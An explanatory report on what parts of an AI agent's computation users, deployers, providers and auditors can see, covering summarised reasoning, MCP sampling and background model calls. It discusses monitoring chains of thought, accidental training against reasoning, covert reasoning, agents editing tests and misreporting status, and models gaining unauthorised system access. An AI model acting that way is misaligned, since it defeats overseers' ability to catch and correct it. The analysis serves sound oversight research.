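# Unobserved Computation in AI Agents and Whether Compute Accounting Can Reveal It

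## What an agent computes and who can see it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on a computer, for example by running commands, editing files, searching the web or starting other programs. A person states a task in ordinary language. The software then runs the model repeatedly, feeding in the result of each action, until the model produces a final answer. The person reads that answer and perhaps a running list of actions, but much of what the model generated along the way goes unseen.

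Unobserved computation is model computation that a given overseer does not see. What counts as unobserved depends on the overseer, because four parties have an interest in an agent's work and each has a different view of it. The user relies on the agent. The deployer runs it for a purpose, as a company does when it gives its engineers a coding agent. The provider, such as Anthropic for the Claude models or OpenAI for the GPT models, serves the model from its own machines. An auditor checks from outside. The user and deployer may be strangers in a large firm, or the same person, as when a lone programmer has a subscription.

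### Tokens, model calls and the agent loop

Language models work on tokens, units of text often shorter than a word. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes tokens as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. Software converts the prompt into these integers, the model generates new ones, and the software converts those back into text.

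A model call is one request and the output it generates. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains that the chips running the model handle a call in two phases. They process the whole input during "prefill", then produce the output one token at a time during "decode", so a 200-token response takes 200 runs of the model. The output can include reasoning, requests to use a tool, and text for the user. Anthropic bills reasoning at the output rate.

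A model keeps no memory between calls, so the software must resend the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, and every earlier message and tool result each time. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* describes this for the company's coding agent. To avoid reprocessing the unchanged opening part, the provider stores its processed form and charges about a tenth of the normal input price to reuse it. The context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined in one call, limits how much the software can send.

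The software that does all this is the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the term for the layer that supplies the tools and manages what goes into the model's context. The harness runs the agent loop:

1. It sends the model a prompt.
2. The model generates some reasoning and then either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a command.
3. If there is a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
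4. It makes the next model call with the longer conversation, and goes on until an output contains no tool call.

When the agent opens a file on someone's laptop, the file's contents become part of the next prompt, so they also go to the provider.

### One request, call by call

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* walks through the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The first model call produces a command to run the project's tests, and the harness returns three failures. The second produces requests to read the source file and the test file. The third produces an edit and a command to run the tests again, which now pass. The fourth produces only text, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now", and a user who reads only that message doesn't see the output of the first three calls.

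Anthropic counts this as four turns. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the agent's answer, so the same job in Codex would be one turn. Model calls are therefore a better unit than turns for comparing records from the two products.

Four model calls is the minimum, because the harness can make others. It offers an automatic mode in which a classifier model approves or denies actions that would otherwise need a person's permission. If the conversation nears the limit of the context window, the harness makes a separate call to summarise the older messages and replaces them with the summary. Engineers call this compaction, and it can lose specific instructions from early in the conversation. The main agent may also hand part of the work to a subagent, a separate run with its own context that returns only a final report. Claude Code now runs subagents in the background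 by default.

Other calls have little to do with the bug. Claude Code makes one to title the session, and background jobs summarise old conversations so that the user can resume them. Anthropic says this background work typically costs under $0.04 a session. When a safety classifier flags a request in certain categories, Claude Code reruns it on a different model and continues the session on that model. A failed request may also need several attempts.

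The test command is the hardest case. It runs whatever program the project's developers wrote, and if that program calls a language model, the harness handles only the command and the text it returns. The same is true of outside tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching services to agents. Nothing in the agent loop requires these tools to report their model calls.

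The table uses Claude Code as an example to show what each party can normally see. It assumes that the deployer has turned on telemetry, the usage data that the harness can export. An auditor gets nothing without the other parties' cooperation, so the last column shows what an auditor could obtain with it.

| Model call | User | Deployer | Provider | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main loop | Tool calls, results, final message; reasoning as a summary or not at all | Token counts and timings; text after a change of settings, but no reasoning | The whole call | The deployer's transcript; full reasoning only from the provider |
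| Approval classifier | The effect of its verdict | The decision to accept or reject | The whole call | The deployer's record of decisions |
| Compaction | At most a notice that it happened | Token counts, with a label for compaction | The whole call | The earlier transcript, if the deployer archived it |
| Subagent | Whatever the main agent passes on from the final report | Token counts by type of subagent; the nested calls, if tracing is on | Every call | The trace, if there is one |
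| Titles and background summaries | The title or summary | Token counts in a catch-all category, "auxiliary" | The whole call | Token totals |
| Re-run after a safety flag | Often just the second model's answer | A refusal event | Both attempts | The provider's records |
| Call made by a program or outside tool | The tool's output | Running time and size of output; the inner call only if the program reports it | The output, once it enters the next prompt; the inner call only if the program uses the same provider | The program's own logs, or those of its model provider |

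### How far each view extends

The entries in the deployer's column depend heavily on settings. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code exports no telemetry unless the deployer turns it on. Once it is on, a shared identifier links each event to the prompt that triggered it, so the deployer can find all the calls that followed from a prompt such as "fix this test". The export omits the text of prompts, responses and tool results unless the deployer changes further settings. The most detailed setting exports every request and response with the entire conversation history, but the harness still redacts the reasoning. OpenAI offers something comparable for agents that run on its platform, through a dashboard where deployers can inspect turns, tool calls and subagents, and see token usage for both the main agent and its subagents.

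A provider sees the most while a call is running, because its machines receive every input token and generate every output token. What it can review later depends on what it stores. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for API inputs and outputs, with exceptions for legal duties and enforcement of its usage policy. Some business customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which the provider does not store their content, though Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

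These terms shifted during 2026. From June 9, Anthropic required zero-retention customers to accept data retention if they wanted its most capable models. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI began testing a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. By September, Anthropic was backing away from its rule after customers complained, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Whether the provider can see an agent's computation may therefore depend on the contract, and may change quickly.

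How much a model's developer can see also depends on which company provides the model to the customer. When customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, Claude Code sends Anthropic no usage metrics from that cloud. Anthropic can then know less about this use than the cloud company that bills for it.

The auditor's position is the weakest. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) formally describe it for services that return only a final output. The provider sees the request, the whole generation process, and the true token and call counts, while the user sees only the request, the output and whatever counts the provider reports. On several OpenAI reasoning models of the time, they measured 25 to 46 reasoning tokens for each answer token, so well over 90% of the billed output was text that the customer never received. They are concerned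 with overcharging, but an auditor looking for misbehaviour would lack the same information. They conclude that outside checks may need a trusted auditor with partial inside access, for instance to encrypted usage records. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) similarly argue, from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, that deployers should insist on independent review and access to the records relevant to an incident.

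### Withheld, unread, unrecorded

Computation can escape an overseer in three ways.

An agent's computation is withheld when one party has a record of it and does not show it to another. In Codex, for example, OpenAI's server returns a summary of the reasoning after each call, along with an encrypted block containing the full reasoning, which the harness sends back with the next request. The user's machine therefore holds the reasoning but cannot read it. For zero-retention customers, according to Bolin, OpenAI stores the decryption key but not the data, so neither side can read the reasoning alone once the call is over. The remedy is disclosure to the user or to someone the user trusts.

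Computation is unread when a log of it exists but nobody examines it. The computation has been disclosed, but reviewers lack the time, the skill, or a way of choosing what to look at. Passi and Singh point out that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to check every action, so some part of the record will always go unread. Logs may also be deleted before anyone reads them. Claude Code, for example, deletes session data from the user's machine after 30 days by default.

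Computation is unrecorded when no log of it was made. The harness has no record of the model call inside the test program, and Anthropic notes that programs started by Claude Code do not inherit its telemetry settings. Crashes also leave gaps, because the harness may then report zero for every cost field. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* explains how to rebuild part of the total from earlier messages, but if no earlier result survives, the user cannot recover the subagents' share that way. Only logging set up beforehand helps with these gaps.

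The remedies do not substitute for one another. A company that hires ten people to read logs will learn nothing about reasoning that its provider keeps encrypted. If the provider then releases all of it, the ten people will have much more to read in the same working hours, and they still won't see calls that no one logged.

The labels also depend on the observer, so calling an agent's computation "hidden" means little without specifying from whom. Tokens that vanish from a user's screen in a crash may still appear on the provider's bill, in which case they are unrecorded for the user but recorded for the provider. A subagent's transcript can be withheld from the user, unread by the deployer, and fully available to the provider's monitor, a program (usually itself a model) that flags activity for people to examine.

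### Computation that never becomes text

The reasoning, tool calls, reports and summaries discussed so far are all text that someone could in principle have read. But to produce each token, the network also carries out a long series of arithmetic steps on lists of numbers, called activations, and only the end of that series yields a token. Activations are never text, even for the provider, so a full reasoning trace would not contain them. Researchers who hold the model's weights can rerun a call and study its activations, but this is laboratory work, which is very different from reading a log.

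A model call can involve a great deal of computation and produce almost no text, as when it takes in a hundred thousand tokens of code and outputs only the word "yes". Other cases are hard to classify. When Codex compacts a long conversation, OpenAI's server returns an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, "preserves the model's latent understanding" of the conversation, but Bolin does not say whether the item contains words.

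For a given model, the number of tokens processed and generated gives a fairly close estimate of the amount of computation, after adjusting for context length and cached input. An observer can therefore estimate how much an agent computed without seeing the text. Claude Code's telemetry, for example, reports token counts but leaves out all the text. Sun and colleagues describe customers who receive a count of reasoning tokens without the reasoning.

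This raises the questions of what could go wrong in computation that an overseer does not see, and whether the amount of computation reveals anything useful about its content when the overseer cannot get that content. An accurate count could expose a large job that no one asked for, but it would not show whether a small job was harmful. The counts also have gaps. For example, one of the main usage fields in Anthropic's agent software leaves out subagents.

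## Reasoning that is summarised, withheld or discarded

Reasoning often makes up most of what a model generates, and users rarely receive it as the model wrote it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, gives a typical example in which a developer asks Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Anthropic's server returns a "thinking" block with a few lines of Euclid's algorithm (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, and so on down to 21) and a text block with the answer. A different model wrote the lines in the thinking block as a summary, although they look like Claude's own working. The server returns Claude's original text only in encrypted form, in a field called the signature.

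### What the providers return and bill

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and summaries began with the Claude 4 models. Anyone can still read raw traces from open models such as DeepSeek-R1. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used R1 and a smaller model derived from it to build four datasets of these traces for *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*.

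No display setting in Anthropic's API now returns the raw reasoning text. By default, all the Claude 5 models return no readable reasoning, and developers have to request the summary. Omitting the summary makes the answer start sooner but doesn't reduce the price. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, reports finding a 600-character signature and no reasoning text in the session logs that Claude Code keeps on disk. McCanna concluded from the documentation that getting the full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement.

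OpenAI doesn't return raw reasoning through its API either. Google sends a summary if the developer turns on that option, and its "thought signatures" serve the same purpose as Anthropic's. With all three companies, as in Codex, the customer's software can send the encrypted material back with the next call but can't read it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | No | No | No |
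| Summary | Available | On request for recent models; by default for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | On request |
| Encrypted reasoning | When OpenAI stores nothing for the customer | With each thinking block | In thought signatures |
| What the customer pays for | All reasoning, at the output rate | All reasoning, at the output rate | All reasoning, added to the output |
| Reasoning token count | Separate figure | Part of the output total | Separate figure |

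Customers therefore pay for the full reasoning even if they see only a summary of it or none of it. OpenAI warns that a call can reach its token limit before the model produces any visible text, in which case the customer pays for the reasoning and gets no answer.

Anthropic also summarises some of the text that Claude writes for people. Several recent models can write a "progress update" before a tool call, a note to whoever is watching about what the model has found and will do next. In Anthropic's example, an agent is investigating a login test that fails after an hour. It reports that the retry code never refreshes an expired token, and that it is about to edit the file responsible. By default, the developer receives an empty field instead of this note. With summaries switched on, the developer receives a summary of it, normally a sentence or two. If summaries are switched on for everything,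 the developer can't tell a progress update from reasoning.

When the harness sends the note back with the next call, the model gets the full version, so the model and the person watching it are working from different texts. These models also write fewer updates during long chains of tool calls, which are probably the hardest runs to follow without updates.

### How much a summary replaces

In 2025, Sun and colleagues reported ratios of reasoning tokens to answer tokens of 25.03 for o4-mini, 25.35 for o3, 38.71 for o1 and 46.33 for o3-mini. At 25 reasoning tokens per answer token, a 500-token answer comes with 12,500 reasoning tokens, so the answer is 3.8% of the 13,000 tokens generated. At o3-mini's ratio, it would be about 2.1%.

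Single calls can be far from these averages. Wang and colleagues report one o4-mini call, on a problem about a ship's speed, that used 2,624 reasoning tokens and 326 answer tokens. That is about 8 reasoning tokens per answer token, a third of the model's average, and the answer is 11% of the output.

These figures all come from models that OpenAI has since replaced, and the ratios for current models could be higher or lower. OpenAI now says that a response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and it advises developers to set aside at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting. OpenAI and Google both report reasoning tokens separately, so customers can work out the ratio for their own calls, but they have to trust the provider's count.

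A summary of 12,500 tokens of reasoning has to leave most of them out. Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas, which a developer needs to find out why an answer went wrong, but someone checking for misbehaviour may need a detail instead. If the model spends one sentence of a long analysis considering whether to alter a test rather than fix the code, a competent summary could omit that sentence. Anthropic also withholds some passages for safety reasons and returns them as encrypted blocks with no readable text, though these may be the passages a safety reviewer would want to see.

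The evidence that reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor comes from work with raw traces. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI gave an agent a partly finished code repository and told it to make all the unit tests pass. A monitor that read the agent's full reasoning, actions and final outputs was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. It's unclear how well the monitor would work with only summaries of the reasoning. Researchers could measure this by running it on the same episodes with the raw reasoning and with summaries, then comparing how often it catches the cheating.

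### Reasons for withholding reasoning

The main commercial reason to summarise or withhold reasoning is to prevent imitation. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of another, and written reasoning is especially useful because it includes the intermediate steps as well as the answer. DeepSeek did this openly with its own work when it trained a version of Meta's Llama model on R1's output. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes rivals doing it without permission, on an industrial scale and with thousands of fake accounts. It also argues that a copied model can acquire dangerous capabilities without the safeguards Anthropic built around the original.

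Anthropic has tightened its protection several times. A user who asks some of its models to write out their internal reasoning in the answer may now get a refusal. For accounts created since August 31, 2026, the API also checks that nobody has altered the part of the conversation that precedes a block of encrypted reasoning. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On those two models, and on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a block works only in the account that created it or in a linked account. Anthropic also gives privacy as a reason for this account restriction, because reasoning can contain personal information that would otherwise leak when someone shares a transcript.

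These measures also hinder outside checks. If a deployer gives an auditor the complete transcript of a suspicious session, including the encrypted blocks, the auditor still can't read the reasoning. If the auditor sends the conversation to the same model from an unlinked account to see what it would do next, the API silently drops the reasoning. The model then responds without the reasoning behind its earlier actions, so it may behave differently than it would have in the original session.

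Another reason is readability. Sun and colleagues describe raw traces as verbose and noisy, with backtracking, speculative branches and occasional hallucinations, which could overwhelm users. That is a good reason to show a summary first, but it doesn't explain why customers who want the original can't have it. They add that hiding the internals lets a provider change its models, prompts and tools without changing what customers see. This is convenient for the provider, but an auditor may need to know about those changes.

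There is also a safety argument for keeping raw reasoning private. If millions of customers read it, some would complain about rude, confused or alarming passages, and the provider would be under pressure to train the model to write more presentable ones. Presentable reasoning could be less informative about what the model is going to do. Keeping the reasoning private lets the provider avoid this training, giving users less transparency but the provider a more reliable record. The argument works only if the provider does leave the reasoning alone in training, which outsiders can't easily check.

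Even if one accepts all of these reasons, they count only against publishing raw reasoning, not against showing it to a trusted auditor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has already had this kind of access in a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (another name for reasoning traces). The access was voluntary, though. Any company could have left the pilot without anyone announcing it, and each could redact non-public information about itself.

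### Reasoning that drops out of the conversation

Providers also control how long a model has access to its own reasoning. Here, a "turn" runs from the user's message to the finished answer. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* stated that the company's API carried over the input and output from each step of a conversation and discarded the reasoning. That is still the default for OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6. From GPT-5.6 on, the default is to keep the available reasoning from earlier turns. Anthropic made a similar change. Its older models kept only the current turn's reasoning, while its recent models also keep the reasoning from all previous turns. With Google's API, the model has access to its earlier reasoning only if the customer's software sends the thought signatures back.

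Discarding reasoning here means leaving it out of the next prompt, though the provider may keep a copy for as long as its retention rules allow. The omission matters for oversight because users often investigate an agent by asking it to explain itself. If a user asks "why did you delete that function?" after the reasoning from that turn has been discarded, the model can only reconstruct a plausible motive from the visible conversation, which might be right.

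Even with the newest models, an agent can lose its earlier reasoning when it switches from one model to another. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within the same family, such as the GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic's rules vary by model, and the strictest apply to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Only these two can read each other's reasoning, and switching from either to any other model drops it. So when Claude Code reruns a flagged request on a different model, the second model may receive a half-finished job with a full list of the first model's actions but none of the reasoning behind them.

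Long sessions also lose material through compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* recommends it for long chats and for tasks with a lot of follow-up work. Anthropic also offers a setting that clears tool results, oldest first, once the conversation passes a set length, and leaves a placeholder for each one. A separate setting clears old reasoning. After a few hours of work, the model's prompt may contain a summary of the early work, some placeholders and the most recent events in full. Neither the model nor an auditor who gets only this final prompt can check the summary against the original.

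### Attempts that lose

Some systems generate several solutions to the same problem and return one. They can choose it by a vote among the answers, a score from another model, or a test such as whether the code runs. The rejected attempts contain complete lines of reasoning and often complete answers, but the user normally sees none of them.

This multiplies the amount of unseen text. If a system makes eight attempts at the 500-token answer above, each with 12,500 tokens of reasoning, it generates 104,000 tokens and the user reads less than half a percent of them.

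OpenAI offers a "pro" mode for difficult tasks, which does more model work than the standard mode and bills the total tokens at the model's usual rates. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the extra work consists of parallel attempts, longer reasoning or both. The customer sees one answer and a larger bill. If the deployer's own harness makes several attempts instead, each is a separate model call that the deployer can log.

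Discarded attempts contain evidence about reliability. Suppose seven of eight attempts to fix a bug fail the tests, and the eighth passes because it contains a special case written just for those tests. A system that selects on test results will return the eighth. The user sees only a success, while someone who saw all eight attempts would realise that the task was hard and that the success needed a closer look.

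Wang and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem. They trained models to predict how many hidden reasoning tokens a call had used, then scored them on a single prediction and on whether any of five predictions was close enough. A simpler training method usually won on the best-of-five score, which can make an erratic system look better because it counts only the best attempt. They attribute this result to the high variance of the method's predictions, and consider the method unsuitable for real audits, which need consistent answers.

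### What a model can do without writing

Who gets to read a model's reasoning matters mainly because models, for now, seem to need written text to do difficult work. The activations behind each token pass through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do a lot of work in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another. To carry out a longer chain of dependent steps, the model has to write intermediate results as tokens in its reasoning trace and read them back in.

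METR's *Progress Report* (2026) used information about the models' architectures to conclude that each company's most capable model cannot carry out long chains of serial reasoning without a chain of thought. METR also tested performance without reasoning on four benchmarks. Overall, it found that the most advanced models relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks, which makes monitoring that reasoning likely to work. METR also had a researcher try to defeat Anthropic's internal monitors. It judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

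In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic reached the compatible conclusion that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Zvi (2026), summarises the company's evidence. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning opaquely, keeping things out of their written reasoning and disguising their actions. Zvi thinks the conclusion is probably true for now but gives the evidence less weight, because a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise that it was being tested.

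How reassuring this is depends on the kind of misbehaviour. Planning a secret project that runs for several days would need a lot of written reasoning, while leaving a failed test out of a report might need very little. Anthropic's definition of misalignment includes scheming within a single pass through the network, which would leave no written trace. METR's result also applies to the models of early 2026 and depends on how companies build them. If a company built a model that passed numbers rather than words from one step to the next, the limit on serial reasoning could disappear and traces could become much less useful to read.

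### Why a full trace can mislead

Even if an auditor obtains the full reasoning trace, it is useful only if the model writes down what it is actually going to do. Training can make the model less likely to do so.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. If the grader sees the model's reasoning, an attempt in which the model writes "I'll fake this result" may lose points. The model can then improve its score either by no longer faking results or by faking them without writing about it. Developers who want to protect the reasoning from this pressure let the grader see only the actions and the answer.

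Anthropic tries to avoid this, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) disclosed that a fraction of the company's training runs had accidentally used the reasoning. Anthropic traced the accidents to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its training environments. In April it froze all changes to those environments for about a month and overhauled the software, partly to make such accidents less likely.

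In its August risk report, which Zvi quotes, Anthropic estimated the share of training episodes affected at 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Zvi treats these figures as lower bounds, with some reason, since Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all the leaks were gone before it found more.

Anthropic's first estimate for Mythos Preview was higher, at about 8%. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites this figure and notes that the error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since the first counts reasoning that was visible to the reward function, while the later one counts episodes with a leak that Anthropic then trained on.

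Even a few percent may have had an effect. According to Zvi, Anthropic believes the leak substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through the model's reasoning, as shown by SHADE-Arena. In that test, a model pursues a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one while a monitor tries to catch it. Anthropic didn't find evidence that the model's reasoning had become less faithful, meaning less true to how the model reached its answers. These findings can both be right, because a trace can be accurate about everything it mentions and still leave out what a monitor needs.

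OpenAI has had the same problem. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders could read the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI discovered this by building an automatic detection system and running it on past training runs. It also presented evidence that the training had not damaged monitorability, so the effect may depend on what the graders rewarded.

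Even if a developer never grades a model's reasoning, training may still produce traces that omit what an overseer is looking for. TurnTrout, an alignment researcher, describes experiments with colleagues on what they call feedback spillover, in which penalising something in a model's output also suppresses it in the reasoning. One cause is that each token depends on the ones before it. Reasoning that looks safe makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training that rewards the answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. Two countermeasures made the reasoning easier to monitor in two of the three settings they tested, with no loss in task performance.

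Investigators also cannot settle every question by reading a trace after the fact. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company suspected motivated reasoning. The models had been told that the environment was a simulation, and they may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing it. A month later, Anthropic had not established to what extent the models had realised that they were on the real internet, or whether they had knowingly ignored the signs. To find out, it was rerunning the models with targeted changes to the environment and examining their internal states directly.

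## Model calls made by tools and client software

Even a complete reasoning trace from the main agent would omit the model calls that other software makes during a session. A tool server can send a prompt to the user's model, the harness makes calls for its own upkeep, and agents write programs that call models when they run. The user wrote none of these prompts, and a tool result may be the only sign of them in the main conversation.

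### Calls requested by a tool server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a feature called sampling, which lets a tool server use the client's model. The server is the program that offers the tools, and the client is the part of the user's application that connects to it. Flores, in *Copilot CLI Weekly*, gives the example of a code analysis server that needs a plain-language summary. With sampling, the server's developer can use the user's model to write the summary instead of paying for a model.

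The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), describes the exchange:

1. The main agent calls a tool, and the client passes the call to the server.
2. The server replies that it needs more input. Its reply contains a sampling request with a prompt, a limit on output tokens and, optionally, a system prompt and model preferences.
3. The client shows the request to the user, who can approve, edit or refuse it.
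4. The client sends the approved prompt to a model. The server can suggest a model, but the client makes the choice.
5. The client shows the output to the user for a second approval.
6. The client repeats the original tool call with the output attached.
7. The server finishes its work and returns an ordinary tool result.

The main agent's conversation needs to contain only the original tool call and the final result. If the user refuses the request, the client can drop it without telling the server, so the server's log may not show the refusal.

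The server needs no API key, so whoever pays for the client's model also pays for the server's requests. According to *The Complete MCP Experience* (Kirschner, Peet and Leonhardt, 2025), sampling in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, runs on the user's existing model subscription, and the user picks which models a server may use. The server gets back the output, the name of the model and, if known, the reason the model stopped. The standard result has no field for token counts, so the server's developer can't tell the user exactly what the requests cost.

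A server can also include its own tools in the sampling request, run whichever ones the model chooses, and send a new request with the results. In the specification's example, a server asks about the weather in Paris and London. The model requests a lookup for each city, the server runs both, and a second model call writes the answer. The client has sent the server three tool-call messages and made two model calls, while the main agent made one tool call. An auditor comparing the server's log with the main conversation would find that the counts don't match, although nothing has gone wrong. The specification recommends that both sides limit the number of rounds but sets no maximum itself.

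Human approval is also only a recommendation. Under the specification, a person "SHOULD" always be able to deny sampling requests, and standards use "SHOULD" for advice and "MUST" for requirements. The specification also recommends that clients let users edit prompts and review outputs. A client can therefore comply while approving every request automatically, though it must respect the server's limit on output tokens. Automatic approval avoids interrupting the user, who is asked for approval four times in the full version of the weather example. The specification's security considerations include rate limits and checks on message content, but not logging.

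### Whether clients mark these requests

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026), a security analysis, examined the client programs Claude Desktop 1.2.3, Cursor 0.44 and Continue 0.9. It reported that none of them marked sampling messages, so a user couldn't tell a server's prompt from their own. The analysis was based on the December 2024 version of the protocol, which let a client present both kinds of prompt identically.

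These clients may not have supported sampling. Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, a list maintained by volunteers, doesn't include sampling among the features of any of the three. A Cursor user also requested sampling in *MCP Sampling Support* because Cursor lacked it. A client that doesn't support sampling has no sampling calls to mark. Both the list and the request are undated, so they don't establish whether the tested versions supported sampling. Maloyan and Namiot didn't test goose, Amp or fast-agent, which the list shows as supporting sampling. The list doesn't show sampling for Claude Code or Codex, so it was probably not a source of unseen calls in either product when volunteers wrote those entries.

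At least one later client does ask the user to review each sampling request. According to Flores, GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, added sampling with this review prompt in a prerelease version in March 2026.

### The withdrawal of sampling

On July 28, 2026, the protocol's maintainers released a revision that made sampling easier to trace and also began to phase it out. Under earlier versions, a server could start a sampling request itself over an open connection. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) now requires the server to put the request in its reply to a call from the client. Each sampling call therefore has a parent call, which an execution log could record.

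Model Context Protocol's maintainers promise in their release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, but they tell developers not to adopt it in new software. They can remove it no earlier than the first revision released on or after July 28, 2027, according to *Deprecated Features* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and could keep it longer.

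*Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026), the proposal behind the change, gives several reasons. Few clients had adopted sampling since its introduction in November 2024. It was hard to implement correctly, partly because it required human approval, and it gave malicious servers a way to misuse the client's model. Servers could also call a model provider directly instead. *Sampling*, a Model Context Protocol guide for TypeScript programmers, now recommends this, with the server's developer supplying the API key.

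Replacing sampling with direct provider calls makes the calls harder for the user to see. With sampling, the prompt and output pass through the client, which can show, log or block them. When a server calls a provider directly, the server's operator pays for the call and holds the records, and the user gets only the tool result. Van Gent judges the change good for security overall, which is plausible because servers lose access to the user's model. But the proposal's security assessment doesn't account for the loss of the approval step or of the client's records.

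The same revision deprecated MCP's logging feature, which let servers send log messages to the client. Developers are now supposed to use ordinary program logs or OpenTelemetry, a common standard for exporting usage data. Either could record a server's model calls, but the user or deployer would see those records only if the server's operator shared them.

The client's usage statistics don't fill this gap. Claude Code's usage screen shows each MCP server's percentage of recent use, but Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* explains that this share counts only the requests to Claude that consumed one of the server's tool results. If a server made a thousand model calls of its own and returned one line of text, its share would count only the requests that used that line. Before version 2.1.222, the share could also be too high, because once a server had been called, Claude Code attributed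 every later request to it.

### Calls the harness makes for its own upkeep

The harness's upkeep calls, such as those for session titles and approval checks, often have a large input and a very small output. The model may have to process much of the conversation to write a title of a few words or to answer an approval check, which may need only a yes or a no.

Some of these outputs affect oversight directly. Someone supervising six background agents may read only their status lines, each produced by a model call that summarizes a long transcript. If a status line reads "running tests" while the agent is editing the tests so that they pass, the supervisor has little reason to open the transcript.

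These calls can also use many tokens. The developer post *Claude Code burns ~15-20% of your tokens on a 3-word status line* (Flamerix AI, autumn 2026) reports that while agents worked in the background, Claude Code resent each agent's transcript to a model about every 30 seconds to update a status line of about three words. Flamerix AI found the calls through the usage data that Claude Code exports, and estimated that they accounted for 15–20% of tokens. The post offers a script that loads before Claude Code starts and turns off the feature, called "agent_summary".

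Suppose a background agent has a transcript of 60,000 tokens and works for ten minutes. If the harness makes a status call every 30 seconds, it sends 1.2 million tokens over 20 calls, and the model returns about 60 words in total.

The 15–20% estimate is plausible, because the agent's own calls also resend the transcript. If both kinds of call are about the same length, the estimate implies that the agent makes four to six calls for each status call, or one every five to eight seconds. An agent that is reading files and making small edits could easily work at that pace. An agent that spent most of its time waiting for slow tests would make fewer calls, so the status line's share would be higher as long as the updates continued. The share would be lower for someone who does most of their work in the main conversation.

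However, a share of tokens isn't the same as a share of the bill, because the provider charges less for text it has already processed and stored. In a sample session that Anthropic uses to explain its usage screen, reads of stored text make up 94% of the roughly 996,500 tokens but only about half of the $0.55 cost at list prices. If the status calls mostly reread stored text, they probably accounted for less than 15–20% of the cost.

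Anthropic's figure of under $0.04 for background work in a typical session covers titles and summaries of old conversations. A session with several agents running in the background could cost far more, so the figure doesn't contradict the estimate.

The user's screen showed the status line but not the calls behind it, and a total token count would have included those calls without identifying them. A developer who introduced Claude Code and GitHub Copilot to a team argues in Tech Adventures in Business Central's *"Dev X used 200k tokens with Opus" is not telemetry* (2026) that a total like the one in the title is enough for a bill but useless for making decisions. Claude Code's built-in analytics could show that ten people had used plugins but not which plugins. The developer switched to the OpenTelemetry data that both products export, the kind of data that exposed the status-line calls.

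### Programs that call a model themselves

The harness makes its own upkeep calls, so it can count them, but it can't count calls made by a program the agent has written in the same way. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to sort 4,000 customer complaints by subject. Reading them all in the main conversation would be slow and might exceed the context window, so the agent instead writes a short program that sends each complaint to a model and saves the answer.

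The program sent its 4,000 calls directly to the provider, so the log of the main conversation would contain only the program's text, the command that ran it and perhaps the output "4,000 complaints sorted". If each call used 800 input tokens and 50 output tokens, the program used 3.4 million tokens, almost none of which reached the main conversation.

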